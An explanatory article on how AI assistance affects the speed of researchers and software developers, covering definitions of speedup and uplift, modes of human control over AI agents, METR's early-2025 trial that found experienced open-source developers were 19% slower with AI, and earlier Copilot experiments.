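# How much AI assistance speeds up researchers and software developers who stay in control

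## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up an expert?

AI assistance means that a person uses an AI system while directing the work and taking responsibility for the result. Most of these systems are now large language models, programs that produce text and computer code in reply to written requests. A developer can ask one to finish a line of code, a biologist can ask one to condense forty papers into a page, and either can hand a whole job to an AI agent, a system that takes many steps by itself, such as editing files and running programs. Economists, software companies and AI laboratories try to measure how much faster skilled people work with this help. Their results matter for decisions about buying tools, forecasts of AI research, and the debate over whether AI systems should be allowed to act without human approval.

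The gain is usually called "uplift", a word with no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the conflicting uses. RAND, a research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word for the help AI might give to people who want to do harm. OpenAI has applied it to the improvement from one model version to the next. For ordinary expert work, the useful definition is the broad one, any measured gain in productivity from having AI. It doesn't specify whether to measure hours or the value of the output, or which tasks to include.

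### Speedup factor and time change

The simplest measure is the speedup factor, the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A factor of 2 (2x) means the task takes half as long with AI, and a factor below 1 means AI slowed the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, called this ratio the "time savings factor" in a study of its own staff's sessions with a coding agent.

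Many trials report a time change instead, the percentage by which task time rises or falls with AI. To convert, add the percentage to 1 and take the reciprocal. Tasks that take 19% longer have a speedup factor of 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x. Tasks that take 18% less time have a factor of 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22x. (Both percentages come from the update that METR (2026) gave on its trials with open-source developers.)

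| Time change with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|
| 19% longer | 0.84x |
| none | 1x |
| 18% shorter | 1.22x |
| 50% shorter | 2x |
| 75% shorter | 4x |
| 90% shorter | 10x |

When the time saved is already large, a few more percentage points raise the speedup factor a lot. Going from 75% to 90% less time takes the factor from 4x to 10x. Phrases like "a 20% speedup" are also ambiguous, because they could mean 20% less time, which is 1.25x, or 20% more output per hour, which is 1.2x.

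The speedup also depends on whose time is counted. Suppose a job takes a programmer two hours by hand, and an agent does it in one hour while the programmer spends ten minutes writing instructions and checking the outcome. The speedup is 2x in elapsed time and 12x in the programmer's own time. In its study of staff sessions, METR measured people's attention by adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person had typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several agents were running. Developers in METR's trials reported their own hours, and some found this hard because they did unrelated work while the agent ran. Comparing times also assumes that the result is the same with and without AI, but some of these developers said that the code differed in quality, or in how much documentation and testing came with it.

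The speedup over a whole day is also smaller when AI speeds up only some tasks. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent at 4x speed and four hours in meetings at 1x. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 hours of coding and 4 of meetings, or 20 hours instead of 8, so the speedup for the whole day is 2.5x. But without AI, the researcher wouldn't have worked 20 hours. They would have written less code, and perhaps different code, so a single speedup factor isn't enough to describe the effect of AI.

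### Three measures of uplift

In May 2026 METR published a note on task substitution, the shift people make towards work that AI has made faster. METR distinguishes three quantities. Uplift on old tasks is the speedup on the mix of tasks a person did before AI was available (METR suggests picturing an average workday in 2021). Uplift on new tasks is the speedup on the mix a person chooses once AI is available, including whatever they still do by hand. Value uplift is how many times more valuable the person's total output is with AI than without it. Under some simplifying assumptions, value uplift is at least the uplift on old tasks and at most the uplift on new tasks.

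In METR's example, a software engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. With AI, a document still takes an hour but a pull request takes half an hour, so the engineer, still splitting the day evenly, finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

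The old tasks, four of each kind, took 8 hours without AI and would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours with it, so uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, a gain of 33%. The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 hours without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, a gain of 50%.

Calculating value uplift requires a formula for value. METR assumes that value equals the square root of documents times code changes, so code is worth more when there are documents to go with it, and vice versa. With this formula, an even split of the day is always the best choice, however fast coding becomes. The old day scores √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new day √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a gain of about 41%. Measuring in hours gives the same answer. To score 5.66 without AI, the engineer would have to produce 5.66 documents and 5.66 code changes, which takes 11.3 hours, 41% more than 8.

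The ranking holds because the engineer chooses the mix of work. With AI, the old day's work fits into six hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third more of everything, 5.33 documents and 5.33 code changes, and be 33% better off. An engineer who picks a different mix must value it at least as much, so value uplift is at least 33%. Without AI, the new mix would take 12 hours, so an eight-hour day would hold two thirds of it. The engineer could have worked that way but chose four documents and four code changes, which must therefore be worth at least two thirds of the new day. Value uplift is therefore at most 50%. This is a classic result about price indices, which METR traces to Konüs in 1924, with hours in place of money.

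*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to the note, gives two conditions for the argument. The person must choose the mix of tasks that gives the most value for a fixed amount of time, and doing twice as much of everything must be worth twice as much. The second condition may not hold, since a scientist's tenth paper of the year may be worth less than the first. When value only ranks outcomes and has no natural unit such as revenue, Cunningham and Whitfill use hours instead, as in the 11.3-hour calculation. Without the second condition, that answer depends on whether the calculation uses the old day's level of value or the new day's.

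The ranking can also fail if the person misjudges how much AI helps on each task. Suppose AI lengthens a code change from 1 hour to 1.25, but the engineer believes it helps and moves from four hours of coding a day to six. The old day's tasks would take 9 hours with AI instead of 8, or 0.89x the speed. The new day's two documents and 4.8 code changes would have taken 6.8 hours by hand, or 0.85x the speed. By METR's formula, the new day is worth only 0.77 times as much as the old one, which is lower than either speed measure. This mistake is plausible, since developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed. METR adds that people may use AI now to learn it for later, and that there is no canonical way to divide a day into tasks.

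The three measures stay close together when AI changes task times modestly, but in METR's extreme example an engineer could honestly report any of three very different gains. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. An engineer who splits eight hours evenly between the two produces four documents and 0.8 of a code change without AI, and four of each with it. Uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 4.8, a gain of 67%, because the original work would take 4.8 hours with AI. Uplift on new tasks is 24 ÷ 8, a gain of 200%, because the new work would take 24 hours without AI. Value rises from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to 4, a gain of 124%.

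### Cadillac tasks

The gap between speed and value is widest for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which a person does only because AI has made them take so little time. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, lists some from the office: a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, a web interface for watching long agent runs, and a complete redo of a project's statistical method for one sanity check. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps when an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. He had not built them when AI saved him less time, and they take this as evidence that the apps were never worth much to him.

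METR (2026), reporting on a survey of technical workers, shows how a few hours of work that someone would not have done without AI can inflate a speed figure. In its example, an academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI does not touch, and four hours having AI build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 3.9x. If the academic built no websites before, uplift on old tasks is exactly 1x, and the value of the week has risen by the value of a small website.

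Cadillac tasks have some value, and Kwa suggests a way to set a lower bound on it. If an hour with AI produces something that would have taken 25 hours by hand, and the person spends the hour sensibly, the result is worth at least one hour of their normal work, or 4% of the time it appears to save. They never did it by hand, which implies it was worth less than 25 hours, but measuring speed always gives the full 25.

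Kwa wants to estimate what he calls researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total effective output. This is value uplift applied to the whole job, including thinking, writing and meetings.

### Four modes of use

The time a tool saves also depends on what the expert lets it do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from ability, since a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They trace one request through five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Four broader modes are enough for measuring speed, and the same request can illustrate them. In it, an economist asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

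In answer-only use, the AI answers questions or suggests text, and the human carries out every action. The economist decides to read the existing reports before working with any data, types the searches, downloads the datasets and runs the analysis. The AI proposes search terms, summarises a report on request and suggests the next lines of code.

In step-approved use, the AI proposes actions and the human must approve each one before the AI carries it out. For example, the AI offers to download a table of employment figures, and the economist agrees. It then offers to drop the rows with missing wages, but the economist refuses and asks it to handle them differently.

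In supervised delegation, the expert hands the whole task to an AI agent. The economist passes on the request and comes back to a finished report with code and charts, then checks the references, reruns the analysis and sends any errors back for the agent to fix. The agent has chosen the datasets and made dozens of small decisions that the economist will discover only by looking for them.

In unattended use, AI agents choose and carry out work without a human steering or reviewing each task. Agents might pick the research question, write the report, and start on the follow-up its results suggest. This is close to what Feng and colleagues call the observer level, where the user can only read an activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

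Commercial coding agents let the user move between these modes. Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code describes a manual setting for step-approved use, in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the automatic setting, now the default for interactive sessions, the agent works without routine prompts while a second AI model checks its actions. OpenAI offers a similar range for its agent Codex, from asking before any command outside a trusted set to never asking. Whether the user is supervising delegated work or leaving the agent unattended depends on whether anybody reviews the result, not on the setting.

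In answer-only and step-approved use, the expert controls every action. In supervised delegation, the expert sets the goal and can reject the result but doesn't control the steps in between. In unattended use, the expert doesn't review the result either. A human-in-the-loop restriction allows only the first two modes. An expert who approves a plan and then lets the agent carry it out without approving each action has broken the restriction. The speed given up under the restriction is the speedup factor without it divided by the factor with it, for the same model. If a model gave 3x when free to act and 2x under the restriction, the speed given up would be 1.5.

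It is debatable whether the rule gives the expert real control. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", in which a bored user approves everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents, argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action. On that view, an expert who watches an agent and interrupts it may be supervising better than one who clicks "yes" to every action. The rule still uses approval as its test, which has the advantage that others can check whether someone followed it.

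### Kinds of evidence

In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who gets AI, or which tasks it may be used for, so the two groups are otherwise the same on average. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such experiments, notes that this holds even for differences nobody can observe, which is why a difference in outcome counts as the effect of the treatment. This reasoning fails if the group without AI gets the treatment too, for instance when people in it secretly use a chatbot. A sound trial shows the effect for its own participants, tasks and tools, which may not carry over to next year's model. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) contrasts laboratory experiments, which isolate the cause more cleanly, with field experiments in real workplaces, which reveal more about actual work.

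A before-and-after study compares people's output with AI to their own earlier output. It costs little to run and can cover a whole company, but it is valid only if nothing else changed in the meantime, and companies hire, reorganise and change deadlines. It helps to subtract the change over the same period in a group that did not get AI, as long as both groups' output would have changed in the same way without AI.

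Researchers can survey people about how much AI helps them. Surveys are quick, cover many kinds of work, and are almost the only way to ask about value directly. METR, for example, asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, a team would need to hire to replace them. But respondents have to guess what would happen without AI, and people who finish a survey on AI may have unusual views on it.

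Usage logs record what people did with an AI tool, often on a very large scale. They don't show how long the same work would have taken without AI, so researchers have to estimate it, and METR's study of its staff used another AI model to do so. The logs also omit work done outside the tool, such as a careful human review after the session closed.

These methods tend to measure different kinds of uplift. Logs cover only the new tasks for which people used AI. A trial with a fixed list of pre-AI tasks would measure uplift on old tasks. METR's trials probably fall in between, because the developers chose their tasks knowing they might be randomly assigned to work without AI.

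That choice can create a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. One developer told METR that they held back tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, because the tasks might be assigned to the "no AI" condition. Other developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Suppose a developer has one of these 20-hour tasks and another task that takes 4 hours with or without AI. Together they take 24 hours without AI and 6 with it, a speedup of 4x. A trial that includes only the second task would measure 1x, and a log that contains only the first would show 10x.

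## Why did experienced developers take longer with AI in early 2025?

The participants in METR's first trial with open-source developers already knew their work very well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and they still believed after the trial that it had.

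### How the trial worked

The 16 developers contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. These included scikit-learn, a library for machine learning, and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, a project had 1.1 million lines of code, and each developer had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it.

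Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting large items into tasks of two hours or less where possible. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI. One task was to fix a function that split text into sentences but counted each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. After the coin flip, the developer had to work without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

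The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI available and 110 without. When AI was available, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor can suggest the next lines of code, answer questions in a chat, or work as an agent whose edits the developer accepts or rejects. Of the four modes, the trial covers a mixture of answer-only use and supervised delegation of small pieces of work. The supervision was close, since 75% of the developers reported reading every line of AI code they used.

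METR paid the developers $150 an hour and gave them a half-hour training call on Cursor. The developers timed their own active work on each change until it was ready to merge into the project. They also recorded their screens, and people with programming experience labelled what the developers were doing, moment by moment, in 143 hours of the video.

### How the researchers estimated the effect

A simple comparison of averages overstates the slowdown. Tasks with AI took 34% longer than tasks without it, but the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Before the coin flips, the developers had estimated that tasks in the AI group would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for tasks in the other group. Differences this large are common by chance.

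To correct for this, the researchers fitted a regression, a formula that separates the effect of AI from the difficulty of the task:

log(T) = α + β × AI + δ × log(F) + ε

T is the time the task took, and F is the developer's estimate of how long it would take without AI. AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. β measures how time differed when AI was allowed, for tasks that had the same estimate. Because the formula uses logarithms, the percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.174 gives the 19% slowdown.

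METR's 95% confidence interval for the increase in task time with AI is 2% to 39%, or a speedup factor between 0.98x and 0.72x. The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI slowed these developers, but it doesn't show precisely by how much. It measures the effect of having AI available, which isn't quite the effect of using it. Developers didn't use AI in 16.4% of the recorded tasks where it was available.

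### The gap between belief and measurement

The researchers compared the measured effect with three kinds of prediction and with what the developers believed afterwards.

| Who estimated | Time change with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% shorter | 1.25x |
| 34 economics experts | 39% shorter | 1.64x |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter | 1.61x |
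| Measured in the trial | 19% longer | 0.84x |

The developers' estimate afterwards was 39 percentage points off the measurement. In terms of speedup, they thought AI had made them 1.25x as fast when it had made them 0.84x as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by about half.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. They could also tell to some extent where AI would help more, since Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks for which the developers forecast the largest savings. But they expected AI to speed them up on average, and it slowed them down.

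After the trial, developers gave their estimate by answering a single survey question about all their tasks together. Some had their exit interviews as late as six weeks after their last task. No developer had done the same task both with and without AI, so they had to imagine the comparison.

The outside experts made worse forecasts, although the researchers described the study design and the projects to them and offered up to $50, or in some cases $100, for accuracy. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. The most pessimistic economist predicted that tasks would take 82% longer with AI, but half of the economists expected AI to save at least 37.5% of the time.

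One participant later published notes on 19 tasks. A test-writing task with AI took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the expected one hour, and an investigation of slow tests took more than four hours instead of 30 minutes. These two overruns are weak evidence by themselves, because some estimates for tasks without AI were also far too high or too low. But the participant found the study's result believable in retrospect, because the notes were full of false starts with the AI. Trying to get the agent to do everything had turned repetitive work into a more engaging game, but the participant didn't think it had made the work any faster.

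### Where the time went

The researchers had usable, labelled recordings of 74 tasks. When developers had AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and more time writing prompts. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

In a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, these shares come to about 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 minutes of waiting. The developer would finish sooner with AI only if it saved more than that time plus the time spent on prompts. These estimates are rough because the people labelling the videos started with the shorter ones.

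### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed and six probably did not, and they couldn't settle the other ten. They drew on interviews, recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks, and they warn that these groups are too small for firm conclusions.

One likely cause is that the developers were too optimistic about AI. They didn't have to use it, so if they had noticed it was wasting their time, they could have stopped, and the slowdown should have been close to zero. They kept using it because they thought it was helping.

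The developers' knowledge of the code also left the AI less to contribute. AI slowed them more on types of task where they rated their experience 4 or 5 out of 5, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in a project's workflow) thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, describing a specialised part of the code that its maintainer knows thoroughly, said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

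The AI seems to have performed worse because the projects were large. Developers described it changing unrelated parts of a file, or making a large reorganisation that added as many errors as it removed. It also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer knew that an odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it, but found such things very hard to explain to the model.

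The fifth likely cause is unreliable output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and 56% of developers often had to make major changes to the AI's code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and solved it by hand.

An AI assistant can often produce usable code and still slow a developer down. Suppose each attempt takes ten minutes of prompting, waiting and checking, and saves 20 minutes of coding if the result is usable. If 44% of attempts are usable, the average attempt takes ten minutes and saves only 8.8. The developer would break even if 50% were usable. Better models can raise the share of usable attempts, and developers can also save time by learning which attempts aren't worth making.

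METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without human help, on 18 of the trial's tasks. The agent's code passed the original developer's tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the results by hand and found none ready to merge. Some didn't do what the task required, and most lacked proper tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules. Every result had at least three kinds of fault. These projects have strict standards, so an agent that solves the central problem may still leave a lot of work to do.

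The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair the agent's work, while the original developers had needed about 78 minutes per task. This suggests that starting from the agent's draft would be almost twice as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the slowdown in the trial. But the researchers had a correct human solution to compare with the draft, while developers in the trial had to find the faults without one and then decide whether the draft was worth repairing. METR also describes the repair times as very rough estimates, and the people who made them hadn't written the original code.

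### Six explanations that the evidence makes unlikely

Neither outdated models nor an unfamiliar editor explains the slowdown. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, and the models they used most, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were among the best available then. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI.

Developers broke the rules too rarely to matter much. In the recordings, they used AI in three of 54 tasks where it was forbidden, at least once by accident. These breaches, and the tasks where developers were allowed to use AI but didn't, made the two groups more alike, so they would tend to hide a slowdown rather than create one.

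Developers also did not finish 13 tasks they had committed to, which could have distorted the comparison if they had given up on the hardest tasks in one group. Among developers who finished all their tasks, the slowdown was 21%.

The developers could have misjudged their own hours, so the researchers repeated the calculation using the length of the screen recordings. They found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own figures for the same tasks. Another 27 tasks had not gone through code review when the study ended, so the researchers had to estimate the time for any later corrections. Even when they assumed an extra hour of corrections for one group and none for the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. Other regression methods gave similar results.

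### Did the developers have too little practice?

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI models, argued that the trial mainly measured developers while they were on a steep learning curve. He thinks that fitting AI into established habits slows developers down at first, and that they may become faster later.

Nate Rush, who co-wrote the trial's paper, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience with their tools. More than 90% of the participants had already used language models, and most knew VSCode, the editor on which Cursor is based. The forecasters had also been told about the developers' experience. They expected a large speedup even though their briefing put the share who had used Cursor at 25%, when it was actually 44%.

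In the trial, developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did made no meaningful difference to the result, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with the tool. This counts against the idea that a few days of practice would have removed the slowdown. It doesn't rule out a longer learning curve, and Rush conceded that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours.

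The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. Willison took this as a sign that practice helps, and Becker and colleagues accept that it might be, but this is only one person. Rush pointed out that heavy users of AI may get worse at working without it, which would increase their measured speedup even if they worked no faster with AI.

Quentin Anthony, one of four developers in the trial who got faster with AI, gave another explanation in The Decoder's news report *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). Anthony, who took 38% less time with AI, blamed the slowdown on developers treating a language model "like a magic bullet", not on a lack of skill. This fits the finding about optimism, since a developer who expects the next attempt to solve everything has a reason to keep trying.

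### Are 16 developers enough?

The 246 tasks were only just enough to distinguish the average effect from zero. Every developer had some tasks where AI was allowed and some where it wasn't, so differences in ability between developers don't explain the result.

AI slowed 12 of the 16 developers, so a few extreme cases probably didn't produce the slowdown. If AI made no difference, and each developer were equally likely to come out faster or slower, at least 12 would come out slower only about 4% of the time. But the sample was small, and a different 16 developers might have given a noticeably different result. METR also recruited partly through its own contacts, and developers who relied heavily on AI may have been less willing to join.

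### Did the choice of tasks matter?

Participants said the tasks were normal work, but smaller than usual. The trial left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Becker and colleagues couldn't tell which way the choice of tasks biased the result, because short, clearly defined tasks suit both AI and experts who know the code.

The developers could also keep tasks out of the trial. One participant wrote afterwards that they hadn't submitted tasks that felt too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI. They found large, open-ended projects hard to fit into the format, and thought AI might have helped more with those. If others did the same, this selection would have hidden some of AI's benefit.

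After the coin flips, developers chose the order of their tasks. If they did the tasks without AI while fresh and the AI tasks while tired, working with AI would look slower than it was. None of them reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't rule it out.

### Did AI make the work better, or just easier?

The extra time may have gone into better or more complete work. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they had AI, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance, and more code isn't necessarily more useful. Some said that AI had encouraged them to make improvements they would otherwise have skipped. But the developers who reported doing more than the task required were slowed less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

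Code quality seems to have been similar with and without AI. Corrections after another developer's review took 15 minutes on average for the AI tasks and 9 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the developers reported submitting only high-quality changes.

Some developers found working with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have accepted a slower pace in exchange for less effort, although others noticed no difference in effort.

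Critics also pointed to the hourly pay, which gave developers a reason to take their time. Developers were paid this way with and without AI, so it would distort the comparison only if AI made it easier to be slow, for instance by creating pauses. One developer did use Twitter while waiting for the AI. The researchers had considered a bonus for each finished task but thought it would encourage developers to split up tasks or lower their standards. A few participants also said being in a study had led them to use AI more than was sensible, but the slowdown was not clearly different for developers who reported using AI as they normally would.

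### How far the result reaches

The trial is evidence that experienced developers working on large projects they knew well lost time when they used the AI tools of early 2025. It provides little evidence about beginners or new projects. It also doesn't show that AI slows most programmers, and Becker and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. They think their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

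The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero, but even its most favourable end is 22 percentage points away from what the developers believed afterwards. In a note on how it communicates surprising results, METR (2025) called this gap between belief and measurement the more robust finding and the one more likely to hold in other settings. It considered putting the gap in the headline, but led with the slowdown because it was a real, measured effect and conflicted with its earlier research on what AI agents could do.

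The models and how developers use them have also changed. Developers in the trial typically had a model write a few thousand tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Running many attempts and keeping the best one might have worked better. The participant with notes on 19 tasks did them one at a time, and later wrote that it would be better to give several agents detailed instructions, run them in parallel, and review one agent's code while the others worked. A developer working this way would lose less time when an agent got stuck. The trial wasn't designed to measure this. METR considers it likely that AI had become more helpful to developers by early 2026, although its late-2025 follow-up couldn't reliably measure by how much.

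## Have other trials, before and since, found a speedup?

Before METR's early-2025 trial, the best-known experiments with AI coding tools had suggested speedups of about 1.2x to 2.3x. They differed from METR's trial in their participants, tasks and measures of output. METR has since run a second trial with newer tools. Its estimates lean towards a speedup, but METR considers them unreliable.

### A web server in 71 minutes or 161

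GitHub, which hosts code for software projects, sells an AI tool called Copilot that suggests the next lines of code, or a whole function, as a programmer types. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in May and June 2022 that asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The server had to read a request for a file and return the right response. The programmers were randomly assigned to two groups, 45 with Copilot and 50 without it.

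The comparison covers only the people who finished, 35 in each group. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it. That is 55.8% less time, a speedup of 2.26x. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.27x to about 9x.

Much about the experiment favoured a large effect. The task was small and self-contained, and it ended when the code passed twelve automatic tests. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Nobody had to fit the code into an existing project or maintain it later. Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code. Several of them worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

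The participants underestimated the gain, guessing that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, while the developers in METR's trial overestimated the effect of AI. The measured figure comes from one short exercise, but it is the most repeated productivity number in the literature covered by *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming.

A later experiment at ANZ Bank in Australia also used set exercises. According to *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), about 100 participants wrote Python programs for six weeks, and those with Copilot worked 42.3% faster. That is a speedup of 1.73x if "faster" means 42.3% less time, or 1.42x if it means 42.3% more output per hour.

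### Nearly 5,000 developers at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied Copilot in the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer between 2022 and 2024. Each company gave the tool to randomly chosen developers before the others. The researchers couldn't time individual tasks, so they counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

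Many developers who could use Copilot did not. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails raised the share to 42.5%. Simply comparing developers with and without access would therefore understate Copilot's effect on the people who used it. To correct for this, the researchers divided the difference in output by the difference in use. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than those without, and the groups' use of Copilot differed by about 18 percentage points on average. If the people who used Copilot produced the whole gain, their output rose by 3.9 ÷ 0.18, or about 22%. The main estimate for Microsoft, which gives more weight to the weeks in which use differed most, is 27%.

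Dividing by a small number also magnifies the noise. The estimates for the three companies are 27%, 18% and 54%, and only the first is clearly different from zero. The combined estimate is 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%.

Cui and colleagues left out a fourth experiment, also at Accenture, because the company laid off 42% of the participants and the data on Copilot use were missing. Under some assumptions about who used the tool, the estimated effect in that experiment is 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21%. The combined result is fairly good evidence that code completion increased output in ordinary jobs, but weak evidence of how much.

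### One task for 96 Google engineers

In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues tried to combine a controlled task with realistic work (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). They gave 96 Google engineers an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, and asked them to turn it into a service that records messages from a made-up product. The engineers worked in Google's own code with its usual tools. Half of them had to turn on three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to the code around it, and made edits that the engineer described in plain English.

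The engineers averaged 96 minutes with AI and 114 without it, a 1.19x speedup. Adjusting for seniority and for how many hours a day each engineer normally codes raises the estimated speedup to 1.27x, or 21% less time. The confidence interval for the adjusted estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more (1.67x to 0.97x), so it just includes no effect. Paradis and colleagues, who were testing their own employer's tools, describe the interval as large.

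### Why METR's design gives a smaller gain

The earlier trials found larger gains with weaker AI tools than METR's developers used in 2025, so better AI can't explain the difference. The design of the trials probably explains more of it.

A set task usually comes with instructions that contain everything the AI needs, while the maintainers in METR's trial relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. Timing on a set task can also stop too early. Suppose a change takes 60 minutes to write and another 40 to clean up and document before it can be merged. With AI, the writing takes 30 minutes, but the draft is messier, so the cleanup and documentation take 60. If the clock stops when the code passes its tests, the speedup is 60 ÷ 30, or 2x. If it stops when the change is ready to merge, as it did in METR's trial, the speedup is 100 ÷ 90, or 1.11x. When METR ran an agent alone on some of its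 trial's tasks, none of the code METR reviewed was ready to merge, even when it passed the tests.

The gains may also have depended on the participants' experience. Peng and colleagues found larger gains among programmers with fewer years of experience, although the pattern could be due to chance. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that output rose by 27% to 39% among developers newer to the company, depending on the measure, and by 8% to 13% among those who had been there longer. This difference isn't statistically reliable either, but it fits METR's finding that AI helped least where developers knew the work best.

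The Google trial gave no such result. Senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more from AI than junior ones, though the difference was far from statistically significant. But nobody in that trial knew the code in advance, so the senior engineers had more general skill and no more knowledge of the files. Familiarity with the particular code may matter more than years in the job.

Counting pull requests can exaggerate a speedup because people can also produce more by coding for longer. For example, an engineer might code for three hours a day and complete three changes. With AI, each change still takes an hour, but coding is more pleasant, so the engineer skips some other work and codes for four hours. Output rises by 33%, but the speedup is 1x. Developers might also split their work into smaller changes, although Cui and colleagues argue that the usual size of a pull request stays fairly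 stable within one company. Counting pull requests can also understate a speedup, because an engineer who spends the saved time in meetings completes no extra pull requests. Cui and colleagues give this as one reason why their estimate is smaller than the one for the web server.

Their estimate also applies only to developers who took up Copilot because their employer offered it, and these developers may have the most to gain. METR timed tasks for every developer in its trial, whether or not they found the tools useful.

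### Does code written with AI cost time later?

In late 2024, Borg and colleagues tested whether time saved with AI is lost again when someone else later works on the code. Nearly all of their 151 participants were professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, 39 with AI and 37 without. The median time was 30.7% lower with AI, a speedup of 1.44x. This comparison wasn't randomized, because the researchers put people who preferred working with AI into the AI group.

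In the second phase, a randomized trial, 75 other developers were each randomly assigned one of the finished solutions to extend without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for developers who inherited AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for those who inherited code written by hand. The interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more for AI-assisted code, so the apparent advantage may be due to chance. Automatic maintainability scores were almost the same, 8.49 against 8.44 out of 10, and tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups.

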